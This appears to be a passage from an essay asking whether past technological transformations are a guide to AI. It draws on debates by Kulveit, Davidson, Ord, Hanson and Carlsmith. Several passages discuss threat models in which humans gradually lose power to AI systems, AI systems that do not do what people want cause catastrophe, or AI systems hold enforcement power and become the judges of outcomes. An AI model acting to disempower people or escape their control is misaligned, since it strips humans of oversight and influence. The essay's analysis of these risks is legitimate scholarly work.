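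Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things while relying on human labour. They argue only that this reliance limited the harm, because a society that could not keep its people alive would eventually collapse. Pensions are weak evidence about a world without work, because retired people can vote and the workers who fund their pensions expect to retire one day.

Norway is a better counterexample, since it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the country put the money under political control, with heavy taxes on oil production and a state fund that invests abroad. Rentier income therefore does not have to make a government ignore its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the government. Its experience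 is evidence that strong institutions can manage a windfall, but it doesn't test whether they can survive once nobody needs their citizens' work.

Tom Davidson makes a more direct objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own the machines and receive all the income, unless AI systems could own property. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. Political leaders and company bosses would also have AI advisers, who could warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson thinks a few people are likely to end up with most of the power. He guesses that everyone losing power while AI systems do what people want is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't.

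People can own something on paper without controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends it. Kings noticed they were losing that power, though, and resisted. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed, and James II lost his throne. The owners of AI might resist losing control just as hard.

But if Davidson is right, the historical precedent is still a doubtful guide to AI. British workers eventually shared in the gains of industry because employers needed their labour, and because they could strike and later vote. If a few people owned nearly everything and needed nobody else's labour, most others would depend on the owners' generosity.

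Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that speed up the loss of human influence but leave out those that would slow it down. People would organise against it, perhaps early. When depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money, and that alone may make it fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take away their influence might strike, protest or change the law before it does. Jedlička calls such an upheaval, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, a "social singularity".

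The history of industrialisation supports Jedlička up to a point. Workers organised, and their protests and unions changed what employers and governments could do. But a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, so this kind of resistance would have to succeed while employers still needed human labour.

If AI replaces most human work, past technological transformations no longer give a reason to expect the gains to spread. If people keep most of the work, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, the past cases still give some reason to expect this, but a weaker one.

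### Could people correct a mistake?

Past changes spread from place to place, so people could learn from one another's mistakes. Leicester tried to control smallpox without compulsory vaccination while other towns enforced it. American cities began treating their water at different times. Factory laws came late, but governments could still regulate the factories.

AI could leave less room for this kind of learning. Kulveit and colleagues note that training a human expert takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power and use it worldwide. Thousands of organisations might then rely on the same system and discover the same fault at once. Lawmakers would also have less time to respond if AI changed society in ten years rather than eighty.

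Narayanan and Kapoor reply that accidents with AI products would mostly harm the places that used them carelessly, which gives governments a reason to regulate. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but they didn't race to build unsafe power stations, because accidents would mostly have harmed their own people. Regulators have also responded to failures of automation before. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new rules that pause trading when prices move too sharply.

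Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of social media is less encouraging, because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although mistakes there could be among the hardest to undo.

Davidson thinks people could deal with a gradual loss of influence as it happened, knowing much more than they do now and with AI to help them. For harms that people can see and reverse, the difference in how harms can be corrected therefore weakens the historical precedent but does not invalidate it.

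The historical cases are not a precedent for failures that nobody can reverse, especially a technology that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to disapprove of it or pass a law against it.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts all of civilisation, including its technology, wealth and moral ideas, one year ahead of where it would have been. He argues that whether this is good depends on what eventually ends human history, whereas the usual view is that it must be good because people get each improvement a year sooner.

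Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, treats the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well things go at each moment. Suppose that humanity has 50 years left, that the first is worth 100 points, and that each later year is worth 2 points more than the one before. The last year is worth 198. Moving everything forward by a year means skipping the first year, and the effect on the total depends on the end date:

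fixed end date: 200 − 100 = +100

end date also moves forward by a year: −100

If the end date is fixed, for example because an asteroid is on its way, people lose the first year but gain an extra year at the end, worth 200 points. If progress brings the end, for example because someone will eventually invent an easily made weapon that kills everyone, the end also comes a year sooner, so people live through the same history without its first year.

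Ord adds that progress may be only partly responsible for the end. Suppose that moving civilisation forward by a year brings the end forward by a fraction f of a year. In this example, the change in value is about

200 × (1 − f) − 100

This is positive only if f is below one half. If the final years were worth ten times as much as the first, f could be as high as 0.9 before progress did more harm than good. So the case for faster progress is stronger if the future will be much better than the present, unless f is 1.

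Historians have shown in detail that progress improved people's lives, but Ord points out that none of their evidence bears on f. The gains in life expectancy since 1750 would look the same whether or not the technology behind them was also bringing humanity's end closer, so Ord says all of that evidence could be "entirely moot".

Ord describes himself as a natural optimist and does not claim that progress is bad. Progress could also lengthen the future, for example by helping people deflect asteroids. Ord doubts that this effect is large enough, because the natural extinction risk is small and the dangers people create seem to be growing. In a paper recommended in one of the *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* on the Progress Forum, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue that faster growth can reduce the total risk, because richer societies are willing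 to spend more on safety and may get through a dangerous period sooner. That is a serious reply, but it relies on a model of how societies respond to danger, not on the fact that past progress turned out well.

Ord's argument is also about speeding up *everything*. People could instead speed up the changes that make humanity safer and slow down those that make it more dangerous, which Ord calls "differential progress". For example, an AI could help doctors develop vaccines and refuse to help anyone design a deadlier virus. Someone could also accept all of Ord's argument and still think that an AI that kept the world as it was in 1750 would have been a terrible mistake, because the argument doesn't settle whether progress is better than no progress at all.

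### Who would be doing the judging?

Humans have judged every past transformation, and the judges have usually included descendants of the people who lived through it. AI might also change the judges, because it could influence what people approve of and AI systems could themselves become the ones whose opinions count.

Robin Hanson thinks this difference matters less than people suppose. Cultures have changed enormously over the last hundred thousand years, and Hanson expects technology and the economy to change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. Even without AI, our human descendants would then soon have values very different from ours, so they would be "unaligned" too, in the language of AI safety. Hanson suspects that people fear AI more than their own descendants largely because AI seems foreign.

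The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to Hanson in an essay from the series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". Hanson argues, in part, that AI systems will be fairly similar to us because companies will design them to do human jobs and laws will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks this claim needs more support. An AI can be good at a human job without having human values, and laws may not protect people if AI systems hold most of the power needed to enforce them.

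Carlsmith takes more seriously the other part of the case, that future humans will be very different from us. Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not force their values on the future. Carlsmith argues that our being glad is a poor test, because almost anyone would be glad of the process that gave them their values. If we accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad that we hadn't interfered.

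Carlsmith proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad, after careful thought, that they had not made us more like them. Aristotle defended slavery. If someone could explain to him why he was wrong, and he came to agree, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Later approval of abolition would then be evidence of more than people's preference for the values they grew up with.

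Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he denies that careful reasoning caused most changes in values. If the Greeks would still have been horrified by us after learning everything we know, then following their example means accepting a future that would horrify us in the same way. Carlsmith asks why that would be good, and he suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks would have been.

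But Carlsmith agrees that there is something uncomfortable about trying to control what future people will value. People can try to prevent a terrible future without freezing today's opinions, by leaving room for changes of mind they would accept after careful thought. This is also different from brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. Someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who has ordinary moral principles. Nobody has changed Sally's mind, because Sally never existed. Even so, Carlsmith thinks we should worry about who gets to divert the boulder.

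As long as the judges are human, this difference only weakens the precedent, because Hanson is right that human values would keep changing anyway. Human judges in different centuries also share some concerns. Parents in 1750 dreaded the death of a child, and people in 2200 probably will too, even if their other opinions would seem strange to us.

If AI systems replaced people as the judges, we could not assume that they shared even this. Their approval might show that the new world was good for *them*, which would matter if they could suffer or be happy. Carlsmith notes that people who worry about AI risk are generally willing to care about the welfare of AI systems. But the AI systems' approval would be no evidence that the change had been good for human beings, so the historical precedent would not apply to that question.
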